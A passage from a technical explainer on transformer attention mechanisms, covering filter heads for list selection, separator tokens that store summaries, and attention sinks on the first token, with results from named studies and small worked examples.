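The model clearly relies on these heads to select an item, but that alone doesn't explain the 0.4% for option letters, because guessing among six options would give about 17%. Disabling a head in this way blocks everything it brings to the final token, so the model may also have lost information it needs to answer with a letter at all.

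Counting and checking a list for an appliance hardly depend on the selected heads. The researchers also couldn't use heads from the selection tasks to change what the model counted, although the counting heads partly worked on selection. Counting probably uses some of the same mechanism, along with other steps that the researchers haven't identified.

Heads found on one of the four selection tasks usually worked on the others, with success rates of at least 70%, except for those found on option letters. The queries transferred less well between tasks. Those from "first" and "last" questions often failed in other tasks, possibly because they mix the category with the instruction to take the first or last item.

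### Other languages and other kinds of meaning

The researchers found the heads using English prompts that put all the items on one line, but the heads also worked with bulleted lists and in other languages. The researchers repeated the experiments on Google's Gemma 2 27B and moved queries within and between English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai. The success rates were all between 76% and 85%, and French queries worked slightly more often in Thai prompts (81%) than in other French ones (78%). Moving queries between single-line and bulleted lists worked about 80 to 83% of the time. Longer lists made little difference in the Llama model, where the success rate was still close to 80% with seven wrong items.

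The kind of question mattered much more. The next table compares the success of moved queries with the Llama model's normal accuracy, using the same 79 heads throughout:

| Question | Moved queries | Normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which is a fruit? | 86.3% | 99.3% |
| Who is an actor? | 83.6% | 98.4% |
| Which landmark is in Peru? | 57.6% | 100% |
| Who is from China? | 50.4% | 99.2% |
| Which word rhymes with "glue"? | 4.1% | – |

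The model answers questions about nationality almost perfectly, yet moving the condition works only half the time. One reason may be that the keys don't always contain a person's nationality. When the researchers told the model, before the list, to recall each person's nationality, the success rate rose from 50% to 63%. A similar instruction to recall the countries of landmarks raised the success rate for landmarks from 58% to 67%. The rest of the gap could come from heads that the search missed because it used only questions about objects.

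The heads also didn't show their usual pattern in examples about counting letters and alphabetical order. Some attention heads can match words by sound, as the rhyme-matching head in Claude Haiku 3.5 does, and the Llama model may use different heads for this.

Smaller models have filter heads too. For questions about objects, moved queries succeeded in 82.6% of tests in Llama-3.1-8B and 85.6% in Gemma 2 9B. All four models come from just two families. Most of these rates come from a single sample of 512 prompts, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

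### When the question comes first

The moved query stops working if both prompts ask the question before giving the list. The success rate is close to zero in the Llama model and falls from 82.4% to 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B. This failure isn't visible in the models' normal answers. The Llama model, for example, is right 99.3% of the time with either order.

The model can use a second method when the question comes before the list. It can check each item as it processes it and store the result in the residual stream at that item. At the end, it only needs to find the item marked as a match. This doesn't work when the list comes first, because the causal mask prevents the model from using the later question when it processes "peach". In programming terms, this second method is eager evaluation, and the method with filter heads is lazy evaluation, because it applies the condition only when the model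 needs an answer.

The researchers tested this by replacing the vectors at each item, in every layer, with vectors for the same word in a neutral text. This keeps the word's meaning but removes any stored result. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came before the list, but was still 96% when the list came first.

The researchers also moved a stored "yes" to a different item. In an example from the conference slides for *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, the prompt asks for the vehicle and then lists a watch, a peach, a truck, a monkey and a knife. The researchers replaced the vectors at "Monkey" with vectors from a prompt that asked for an animal, and those at the other items with vectors from prompts whose questions those items didn't fit. "Monkey" was then the only item with a stored "yes". They also copied the vectors at the last two tokens from a prompt with a different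 question, one layer at a time. When they did this copying in an early layer, the model consistently chose the item with the "yes". When the list came before the question, replacing the items' vectors had almost no effect.

The filter heads still work to some extent when the question comes first. Queries from such prompts succeeded 40% of the time when the researchers moved them into prompts with the list first. The condition is therefore partly present in the queries, but the stored results usually determine the answer.

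*“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, a forum post, reports a result that seems to conflict with this. In three combinations of a Llama model and a subject area, each with at least 90% accuracy for both orders, the models use nearly the same heads in both. The post takes this as strong evidence against stored results as the main method for answering multiple-choice questions. The findings could both be right if the same heads match different information in each order. With the question first, a head's query might match a stored "yes" instead of the property of being a fruit. That query would be the same for every question, so moving it would change nothing.

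### HeadVis and the item that doesn't belong

The Llama researchers started with a task and searched for the heads responsible for it. HeadVis, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, helps users start with a head and work out what it does. Vig's BertViz displays attention within a text that the user supplies, while HeadVis also collects the texts in a large dataset where a head attends most strongly. It lists the tokens most involved and can split any attention score into pairs of features. Anthropic's internal version also lets users type their own sentences and search for the heads that connect two chosen tokens. The open-source version lacks both functions.

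For one head in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5, the most common tokens were place names, with some people and sports teams. Luger and colleagues found examples against the natural guess that the head connects names that belong together. In a text about basketball, the head attended to Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In a sentence they wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. In another, it attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

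Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are all in one country, though one of them isn't. An invented example is "Lyon, Nice, Lima, Paris and Lille are all cities in France". In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the other four. If the head's attention didn't depend on where the cities are, this would happen about 20% of the time.

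To see how the head does this, Luger and colleagues computed a query for each country from a short phrase naming it, and a key for each city from a sentence calling it well known. They subtracted the average country query from each query and the average city key from each key, leaving what is specific to each place. They compared the results by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

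A country's query had a mean similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with the keys of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, before the head's matrices apply, a country and its own cities had a mean similarity of +0.17, so the head turns a positive similarity into a negative one. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression because the head lowers the scores of the country's own cities and leaves the foreign city's score almost unchanged.

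The softmax then turns a low score for four cities into high attention for the fifth. Suppose that a similarity of 1 would give a score of 8 and that the head can attend only to the five cities (both assumptions are invented):

| | Lyon | Nice | Lima | Paris | Lille |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −3.76 | −3.76 | 0.08 | −3.76 | −3.76 |
| Weight | 2% | 2% | 92% | 2% | 2% |

Lima's score is close to zero, but it gets the attention because the other cities score even lower. On a heatmap, this would look as if "France" had matched "Lima". If Marseille replaced Lima, each city would get 20% of the attention.

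The account fits ordinary text less well. Luger and colleagues went back to the examples in their dataset and found that some weren't about places. In others, the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. Many were hard to classify. They conclude that same-set suppression is real but only part of what the head does with places. The 98% success rate is for one type of sentence and doesn't measure how often the head behaves this way elsewhere.

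### Why "Ivory" attends to "a"

One example, from a text about a trip to Zambia, is puzzling. At "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the head put 0.87 of its attention on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", though neither the word nor the phrase has anything to do with a country.

HeadVis split the score into pairs of features. The largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". Luger and colleagues traced the Zambian feature to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit and the only earlier word related to Zambia. An earlier head attends from "a" to this word and writes the same Zambian features that the later head reads at "a". This is K-composition, as in the induction circuit, but the stored information is about a country rather than the preceding token.

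To test the explanation, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names. Attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. Same-set suppression predicts the low values for Zambia and Lusaka. But the median for the other countries is also far below 0.87, so a mismatch with Zambia can't be the only reason "Ivory" attends so strongly.

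The example also differs from the city sentences, where the head attends from a country to the city that doesn't fit, because "Ivory" is itself the name that doesn't fit and attends to a token with information about the country the text is about. Luger and colleagues aren't surprised by this and regard the city sentences as one narrow case of a broader behaviour. They didn't remove the earlier head to see whether attention to "a" would fall, so the evidence for its role is that it writes the features the later head reads.

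### Attention and the model's answer

The Llama experiments measured the model's answers as well as its attention. Moving the queries changed which item the model chose, and disabling the heads made it fail at selection. For the head in Haiku, Luger and colleagues changed only the text and measured only attention. The head responds very reliably to a foreign city in their sentences, but these measurements don't show whether the response helps the model detect the false statement or choose the next word.

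The Haiku study examined ordinary text, where the neat pattern became much less clear. The same could happen with the 79 Llama heads, because nearly all the evidence about them comes from prompts with fixed wording. The researchers also tested some other prompts, such as texts on the project page for *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* that mix true and false statements and end with a question asking which are false. The heads attended to the ends of the false sentences. However, these are selected examples with no success rate, and they still contain an explicit question.

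The Llama heads also attended to the odd one out in examples that asked for it. They may give that item a high score, as they do for a fruit when the question asks for one, whereas the head in Haiku lowers the scores of the items that belong. Researchers could test the Haiku head in the same way, by moving queries. If the query for "Peru" replaced the one for "France" in the sentence about five cities, the head's attention should move away from Lima and spread over the four French cities.

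## Attention to commas, full stops and other separators

Many attention heads give much of their weight to commas, full stops, line breaks and other separators, although these tokens have little meaning of their own. One common explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head puts weight on a separator when nothing in the text matches its query. Another is that earlier layers have stored a summary of the preceding words in the residual stream at the separator, and the head reads this summary instead of the words.

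Suppose a model has read "John hates parties, but Mary loves them. John feels", and a head at "feels" puts most of its weight on the comma. The heatmap can't show whether the head is resting there or collecting the information that John dislikes parties. Experiments can, because the two explanations predict different results:

| Test | If the comma is a resting place | If the comma holds a summary |
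|---|---|---|
| See where heads at the comma attend | Not to the phrase in particular | Some attend to "John hates parties" |
| Measure what the head copies from the comma | Very little | Enough to affect the output |
| Patch in the comma from "John loves parties," | The prediction hardly changes | "John" seems more cheerful |
| Hide the phrase but keep the comma | The information is lost | Much of the information survives |

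### BERT's separator heads

BERT's input starts with a special token, [CLS], and has another, [SEP], after each passage. For *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) recorded the attention of all 144 heads in the base-sized model on 1,000 segments of Wikipedia, each with two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. Heads in early layers often attended heavily to [CLS], those in middle layers to [SEP], and those in deep layers to full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. If attention were spread evenly over a 128-token segment, the two [SEP] tokens would together receive 1.6%.

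Clark and colleagues suggest that BERT may attend to [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas because these tokens are unusually dependable. Training never masks [CLS] or [SEP], and full stops and commas are the most common tokens apart from "the". The researchers also found a similar pattern in a second version of BERT, which ignores capital letters, so it probably isn't an accident of one training run.

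They doubted that [SEP] holds a summary of its segment. Building one would require attention from [SEP] to spread across the segment, but more than 90% of it went to [SEP] tokens. Heads with a recognisable function also attended to [SEP] when that function didn't apply. In one head, for example, direct objects usually attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP].

Clark and colleagues then calculated the gradient of BERT's loss with respect to each attention weight, which estimates how much a small change in the weight would change the prediction error. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, its gradients become very small. Because a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, this gradient has a simple form. If a_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, v_j is the value vector at j, o_i is the head's output at i and L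 is the loss, then:

∂L/∂a_ij = (∂L/∂o_i) · v_j

The gradient is small if the value vector is short, or if it points in a direction that hardly affects the loss. Either way, a head can put much of its attention on [SEP] and add little that matters to the residual stream.

The test measured only the loss from filling in masked words. BERT was also trained to predict whether the second passage follows the first, and the test would have missed any information at [SEP] that helped only with this prediction. Clark and colleagues also draw their conclusion only for [SEP], so it does not show what information the deep heads get from full stops and commas.

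### Attention that cancels out

A head's attention pattern can contain a part that has no effect on its output at all. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, built on a proof of this by Brunner and colleagues from the year before. Let a be one row of the attention pattern, and let V be the matrix with one value vector per row, so that the head's output is aV. In BERT-base, V has 64 columns. If it has more than 64 rows, some combinations of its rows always add up to zero. We can therefore split the weights into two parts at right angles to each other:

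a = n + e, where nV = 0

aV = nV + eV = eV

The part n cancels out, and e is the effective attention. In a small invented example, the text has three tokens and the value vectors have two numbers each. The vectors are (1, 0) for "cats", (0, 1) for "sleep" and (0.1, 0.1) for the full stop. The combination x = (−0.1, −0.1, 1) then gives xV = 0. If the head's weights are (0.10, 0.20, 0.70), the part that lies along x is:

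n = (a · x / x · x) x = (0.67 / 1.02) x ≈ (−0.07, −0.07, 0.66)

Subtracting n from a leaves e ≈ (0.17, 0.27, 0.04). Both sets of weights give the output (0.17, 0.27), but the full stop's weight has fallen from 0.70 to 0.04. Effective weights don't have to add up to one, and some can be negative.

Sun and Marasović trained BERT-base on five language tasks and compared its ordinary attention with its effective attention. They used an automatic classifier to sort the heatmaps by shape. Vertical stripes mostly indicate attention to [CLS] or [SEP]. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, 43% of the heatmaps had such stripes with ordinary attention and 14% with effective attention. The share also fell by more than half in the three other sentence-pair tasks, but only from 18% to 15% in the one single-sentence task.

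They also looked at what [CLS] attends to in the last layer. In most tasks, effective attention gave less weight to [SEP] and punctuation and more to nouns, verbs and pronouns. Attention to [CLS] itself stayed about the same.

These results fit the resting-place explanation, but a low effective weight doesn't prove that a separator is empty. Suppose the full stop's value vector is (0.5, 0.5), the average of the vectors for "cats" and "sleep", which makes it a perfect summary of this tiny text:

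| | cats | sleep | full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Effective attention, full stop nearly empty | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Effective attention, full stop a summary | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

In the last row, effective attention moves more than half of the full stop's weight to the words, even though most of the head's output came from the full stop. Many sets of weights give the same output. Effective attention is the set with the smallest sum of squares, so it tends to spread weight over tokens with similar values.

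Kobayashi and colleagues avoided this problem in 2020 by accounting for the length of the value vectors, much as Elhage and colleagues do in their corrected heatmaps. In the summary example, this method would correctly rank the full stop first. On 992 Wikipedia sequences, it showed that [SEP] and punctuation contribute little to the output of BERT's heads. It showed the same for [CLS], where the two methods disagree.

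### Sentiment stored at commas

The best evidence that separators store summaries comes from models that read from left to right. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the text ends with a phrase such as "John feels very". The researchers measured the difference between the logits of "excited" and "nervous".

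The heads that retrieved information about John's attitude attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and less to the words themselves. This remained true after weighting the attention by the length of the value vectors, so the heads take information from these commas, whereas heads in BERT seem to take little from [SEP].

The researchers then patched in value vectors from a story with the opposite attitudes. They kept the attention patterns fixed so that the patch couldn't change where the model attended.

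| Value vectors replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrases, including the commas | −75% |
| Words before the commas only | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The commas mattered as much as the words. The two smaller changes add up to the large one, which is expected if later tokens take information from the words and the commas separately.

In another version, a full stop ended each phrase and irrelevant sentences followed it. With no irrelevant text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the words before them. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. The model therefore relied more on the full stops as the phrases got further away.

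Real film reviews gave a similar but weaker result. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly. They then removed a single direction in the residual stream that represents sentiment:

| Where they removed the sentiment direction | Drop in logit difference | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 71% | 38 points |
| Commas only | 18% | 18 points |

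Removing random directions from all tokens changed accuracy and logit difference by less than 1% each. Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the model's use of this direction passes through commas. That is true for accuracy, but the share is only a quarter when measured by logit difference.

Models can also store a summary at an ordinary word instead of a separator. In simpler film reviews, heads 7.1 and 7.5 of GPT-2 small wrote the collected sentiment to the word "movie" near the end of the prompt. Models also store information other than sentiment at separators. In the poem that Claude Haiku 3.5 read, the line break after "dream" had a feature for the sound at the end of the line.

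*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) and the Pythia study report different results for different models. *Punctuation and Predicates* tested GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model by setting the vectors at chosen tokens to zero or replacing them with vectors from another prompt. GPT-2 performed poorly without the full stops in layers 0 to 4, but the full stops alone were not enough. The question mark was necessary and sufficient in layer 4 and in the last five layers.

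In all three models, patching the whole first sentence had a large effect in early layers and a much smaller effect in later layers, so the information had moved out of the sentence. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, the effect of patching the first full stop peaked at about the layer where the effect of patching the sentence dropped, as expected if the information moved into the full stop. Patching the first full stop in Gemma had almost no effect, so Gemma must have stored the information elsewhere.

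### Keeping only the separators in memory

While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a memory called the KV cache. If separators hold summaries, the model should be able to discard most of the other tokens. In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct without retraining it. They kept the first three tokens, the 256 most recent ones and every separator in between, including commas, full stops and line breaks. They compared this with StreamingLLM, an earlier method that keeps only the first and most recent tokens.

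The tests were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU:

| Tokens kept | GSM8K accuracy | Cache used | MMLU accuracy | Cache used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.8% | 100% | 65.7% | 100% |
| First 3, last 256 and separators | 77.2% | 47% | 64.7% | 45% |
| First 3 and last 256 | 69.7% | 26% | 62.1% | 38% |
| First 3 and last 380 | 70.9% | 48% | 63.4% | 53% |

On GSM8K, the separators filled about 21% of the full cache and raised accuracy by 7.5 points. Using the same memory for more recent tokens raised it by only 1.2 points. Keeping tokens at regular intervals, such as every eighth or sixteenth, was also clearly worse than keeping the separators.

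The accuracy figures alone don't rule out the resting-place explanation. If heads put spare attention on separators, deleting these tokens shifts that attention to other tokens, which could damage the output even if the separators carry no information. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because every version kept the first tokens, where many heads also put spare attention.

Chen and colleagues hid a sentence in a long text and asked for it after the sentence's words had left the cache. The model could still find the sentence in most cases with SepLLM, but not with StreamingLLM. This result is harder to explain if separators only give attention a place to rest and store no information from the text.

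Chen and colleagues also trained small Pythia models from scratch with the same restriction. One of them, which kept 128 recent tokens, used 32% of the cache and predicted the last word of a passage correctly 33.2% of the time, against 33.3% for the standard model. This is weaker evidence about ordinary models than the Llama result, because the restriction forces a model to store distant text at separators, while nothing in Llama's training required it to do so.

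### Why the explanations hold for different models

The causal mask makes separators a useful place for GPT-like models to store phrases. The vector at "hates" can't represent the whole phrase because the mask blocks information from later tokens, including "parties". The comma is the first token after the complete phrase. BERT has no causal mask, so it could store a summary of the phrase at any token.

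This fits the evidence so far. BERT's [SEP] mainly receives attention that heads don't need elsewhere, and its punctuation also contributes little, though the tests of its punctuation did not include patching. Pythia-2.8b stores sentiment at commas and full stops, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct probably stores much more varied information at its separators. The Gemma result is a reason not to assume the same of every left-to-right model.

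One separator can also play both roles in the same model. Each head has its own value matrix, so a comma can have a long value vector in one head and a very short one in another. The first head can read a summary from the comma, while the second can attend to it with little effect on its output. A claim that "commas store information" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which heads read that information.

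### Adding markers at the ends of sentences

If separators are useful, adding clearer ones might improve a model's answers. Liu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Think in Sentences*, put a marker, the letters "seg" in angle brackets, after every sentence of a prompt. The solved examples in the prompt had the same markers, so the model also wrote them in its answer. Accuracy rose in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task and fell by less than 0.4 points in the other two. The gains were usually larger in small models:

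| Model | GSM8K: plain → marked | DROP (reading comprehension): plain → marked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 73.9 → 81.7 | 38.1 → 50.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.5 → 78.0 | 46.4 → 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.1 → 92.0 | 58.7 → 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.0 → 95.3 | 75.1 → 79.1 |

Extra tokens could help a model wherever they are placed, because they give it more positions at which to compute. To check this, Liu and colleagues placed the same number of markers at random. Accuracy improved a little, but less than with markers at the ends of sentences. Markers at fixed intervals worked best when placed every 32 to 64 tokens, about the length of a typical sentence in these tests, but they were also less effective than markers at the ends of sentences.

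The last token of each sentence attended much more to the marker than to ordinary punctuation. This is consistent with the model storing information at the markers, but a head with nothing useful to attend to could also favor a token that is always the same. The markers might also help by showing the model where one step of a solution ends. In a Llama model fine-tuned with markers, accuracy on MMLU rose by about one point when the model wrote out its reasoning but fell slightly when it answered directly. Liu and colleagues say that causal tests are still needed. One could patch the vectors at the markers from one mathematics problem into another and see whether the model's answer changes.

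### Changing the delimiter between examples

Separators can also have a large effect on scores in few-shot tests. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between the solved examples and tried 30 different characters:

| Model | Lowest MMLU score | Highest MMLU score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% (&) | 52.0% (line break) | 18.3 points |
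| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5% (#) | 65.0% (!) | 23.5 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% (?) | 60.2% (!) | 29.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 80.2% (!) | 16.1 points |

The delimiter's effect depends heavily on the test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's scores differed by only 1.8 points across delimiters. The effect may also depend on training. After ordinary fine-tuning, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU with every delimiter. Su and colleagues give no scores for that model before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear whether fine-tuning made it more stable.

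Su and colleagues looked for a mechanism using a dictionary task, in which the prompt lists keys with their values and the model has to give the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B got between 0% and 95% right, depending on the delimiter. The "attention score" of the correct key rose by 25% when entries were separated by a line break instead of a space. They conclude that a good delimiter steers attention towards the relevant part of the prompt.

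However, these scores come from feature ablation, not from any attention head's softmax weights. Feature ablation removes parts of the input and measures how much the output changes. The 25% rise therefore shows that the model's output depends more on the correct key, which matters more for the answer than a higher attention weight would. It doesn't show which heads are responsible or whether their attention patterns changed.

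Tokenization may contribute to the difference, though the study doesn't test this. A space usually becomes part of the next word's token, while a line break is often a separate token. With spaces, there may be no separate token where the model can store an entry or a head can direct its attention.

The problem seems to arise partly because the model doesn't recognise where each example ends. When Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt naming the delimiter, Qwen2.5-7B's average MMLU score across all the delimiters rose from 49.7% to 63.9%. The delimiters were unchanged, so a poor one had not made the examples unusable.

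## Why so many heads attend to the first token

The causal mask stops the first token of a text from reading any token except itself, so its vector can't summarize other tokens the way a comma's vector can summarize the phrase before it. Yet in GPT-2 small, the first token gets more than half of the attention. In the TOPBOTS article, Vig suggested that the model had repurposed the first word as a default target for when a head has no better token to attend to.

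In the paper on the visualization tool, Vig proposed giving models a dedicated null position for this attention. Vig wasn't sure this would improve predictions, but it would make attention patterns easier to read by separating null attention from attention that really concerns the first word. Researchers have since built several versions of the null position and tested what happens to the first token.

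### How a head can do nothing

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head that should contribute almost nothing has to put most of its weight on a token with a very short value vector.

Suppose a head responds to one kind of word and can read from five tokens. To keep the arithmetic simple, each value vector is a single number: 0.05 for the first token and 1 for each of the others. A matching word scores 10 and any other word scores 0 (all of these numbers are invented):

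| Case | Weight on first token | Weight on the other four | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match, first token scores 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 each | 0.81 |
| No match, first token scores 5 | 0.974 | 0.007 each | 0.07 |
| One match, first token scores 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 on the match | 0.99 |

In the first case, the head adds a meaningless blend of the text to the residual stream. When the first token scores 5, it gets most of the attention weight, and the head adds very little. If the text contains a matching word, that word still outscores the first token, so the head works normally.

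The score the first token needs depends on the length of the text. With 1,000 tokens and no match, a score of 5 would give it only 13% of the attention. It would need a score of about 10.5 to get 97% again, which is higher than the score of a match.

One head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the head's value vectors and found that the start token had the shortest one and the apostrophe the longest. The head's output is therefore very small at most tokens and large after an apostrophe. BERT's heads seem to use [SEP] in a similar way.

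### Dropping the first tokens from memory

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, gave these tokens the name "attention sinks". They developed StreamingLLM so that models could handle very long conversations without a full KV cache. The obvious method is to keep only the most recent tokens, but it fails as soon as the first tokens leave the memory. They tested Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens:

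| Tokens in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

The worked example shows how losing a token with almost no content can do much damage. If we delete the first token from the second case, the other four tokens get a weight of 0.25 each and the output rises from 0.07 to 1. Every inactive head then starts adding a blend of recent text to the stream. Putting line breaks in place of the original tokens works almost as well, so the model needs something at the start of the text, but it hardly matters what the words are.

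The size of the effect varies between models. Keeping the first four tokens lowered perplexity from 460 to 15.0 in MPT-7B, but only from 17.9 to 12.1 in Falcon-7B. Llama-2-7B needed several first tokens. Its perplexity was 3,360 with none, 11.9 with one and 9.6 with four. Xiao and colleagues think it needed several because its training texts had no consistent first token. The developers had cut documents into chunks, each starting with a more or less random token.

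To test this, Xiao and colleagues trained two models with 160 million parameters, one of them with the same extra learned token at the start of every training text, similar to Vig's null position. That model needed to keep only this token to reach a perplexity of 18.01. The ordinary model reached 18.49 when it kept the first token and 18.05 when it kept the first four. The two models performed similarly on seven standard benchmarks, so the extra token made the sink more predictable without noticeably improving the model.

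### When sinks form and what they need

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as a sink head if its average weight on the first token was above 0.3. The table gives the share of sink heads on three kinds of text:

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
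| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

Attention sinks don't require meaningful text, since most heads still have them when the text is random tokens. In models with rotary position encoding, the sinks disappear when the text is one token repeated, because every position then has the same vector and nothing distinguishes the first token from its copies. GPT-2's learned position vectors still distinguish the first token.

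Gu and colleagues also trained many small Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, not counting the token vectors. Sinks appeared between training steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then strengthened. Their location depended on the training data. When the first two tokens of every training text were random, 14% of heads had a sink on the second token and only 2% on the first. When the same token always came second or third, the sink formed on that token.

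The most informative experiments changed the attention calculation. One gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token and whose value vector was always zero. Another gave the extra key a long value vector. A third replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores, so all the weights can be close to zero.

| Attention calculation | Sink on first token | Sink on extra key | Loss |
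|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | – | 3.73 |
| Softmax, extra key with zero value | 0.0% | 73.3% | 3.72 |
| Softmax, extra key with long value vector | 25.9% | 1.5% | 3.71 |
| Sigmoid | 0.4% | – | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, weights rescaled to sum to one | 30.2% | – | 3.74 |

The extra key replaced the first token as the sink, but only when its value vector was short. The null-position hypothesis predicts this, because a head can't do nothing by attending to a token with a long value vector. The two sigmoid versions differ only in whether the weights must sum to one, and that difference determined whether sinks formed. In models with 1 billion parameters, the sigmoid lowered the share of sink heads from 45% to 2.5% but slightly raised the loss, from 3.07 to 3.10.

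### Unusually large activations

In many models, the first token also has a few enormous values in its residual stream, often called massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced these values in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early layers, which usually add them through their feed-forward networks. The values then stay in the stream until layers near the end cancel them.

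Almost any token can acquire these large values if it comes first. In Llama 3 8B, 99.8% of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary do. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early heads apply the same calculation to it in every text. Full stops and line breaks sometimes acquire large values too, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

The large values make the first token easy to recognise, because the model rescales each vector to a standard size before computing queries, keys and values. For example, two different first words might have the vectors (1000, 2, −1, 3) and (1000, −3, 2, 1). Rescaled to length 2, they become roughly (2, 0.004, −0.002, 0.006) and (2, −0.006, 0.004, 0.002). These are almost identical, so both words produce nearly the same key, and a head can learn queries that match this key in any text.

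The first token can contribute little to a head's output even when it has a large activation in the residual stream. In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key and value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens. It still gets high attention scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the large activations strengthen the sink. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) changed one number in the first token's vector just before the feed-forward network that creates the large activations. Setting this number low enough removed those activations and reduced average attention to the first token in the next layer from 0.89 to 0.46. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) goes further, arguing that large activations, rather than the softmax, cause sinks.

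Sun and colleagues tested this link by training versions of a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters from scratch:

| Version | Sink heads | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra rescaling of each block's output | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Bounded function instead of rescaling | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| No training loss at the first 1,023 positions | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

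The second and third models have many sinks without very large activations, while the last has enormous activations but few sinks. Large activations are therefore one way to produce a sink, but sinks can form in other ways when the architecture prevents large activations.

### The sink in GPT-2 small

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out how Vig's original null pattern arises. GPT-2 adds a fixed vector, the query bias, to every query of a head. If b is this bias and k_j is the key at position j, the dot product that determines the score is:

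query(i) · k_j = (x_i W_Q) · k_j + b · k_j

The last term doesn't depend on the reading position i, so it adds the same amount to token j's score for every token that attends to it. In most of GPT-2's deeper heads, this term is exceptionally large for the first token. The first layer's feed-forward network converts the first position vector into a few very large activations, and the heads' key matrices turn these into a key that aligns with the query bias.

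Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the account on 300 texts of 40 tokens, consisting of film reviews, mathematics problems and code. They measured the average weight that tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first token, leaving out the first three layers and the last:

| Change to the model | Weight on first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's own vector to zero, but keep its position vector | 0.561 |
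| Give the first token the second token's position vector | 0.017 |
| Remove the query biases | 0.251 |
| Disconnect the keys from the three largest activations | 0.367 |
| Disconnect the keys from three random numbers in the stream | 0.563 |

Erasing the identity of the first token had almost no effect, while changing its position vector nearly eliminated the sink. The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on the token's position rather than its identity.

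This mechanism can't explain every sink. Many models have no query biases, and rotary models have no position vectors, yet they form strong sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks form in different ways in different architectures. Since training keeps producing sinks despite these differences, it is more likely that they are useful to the models.

### Limiting how much tokens mix

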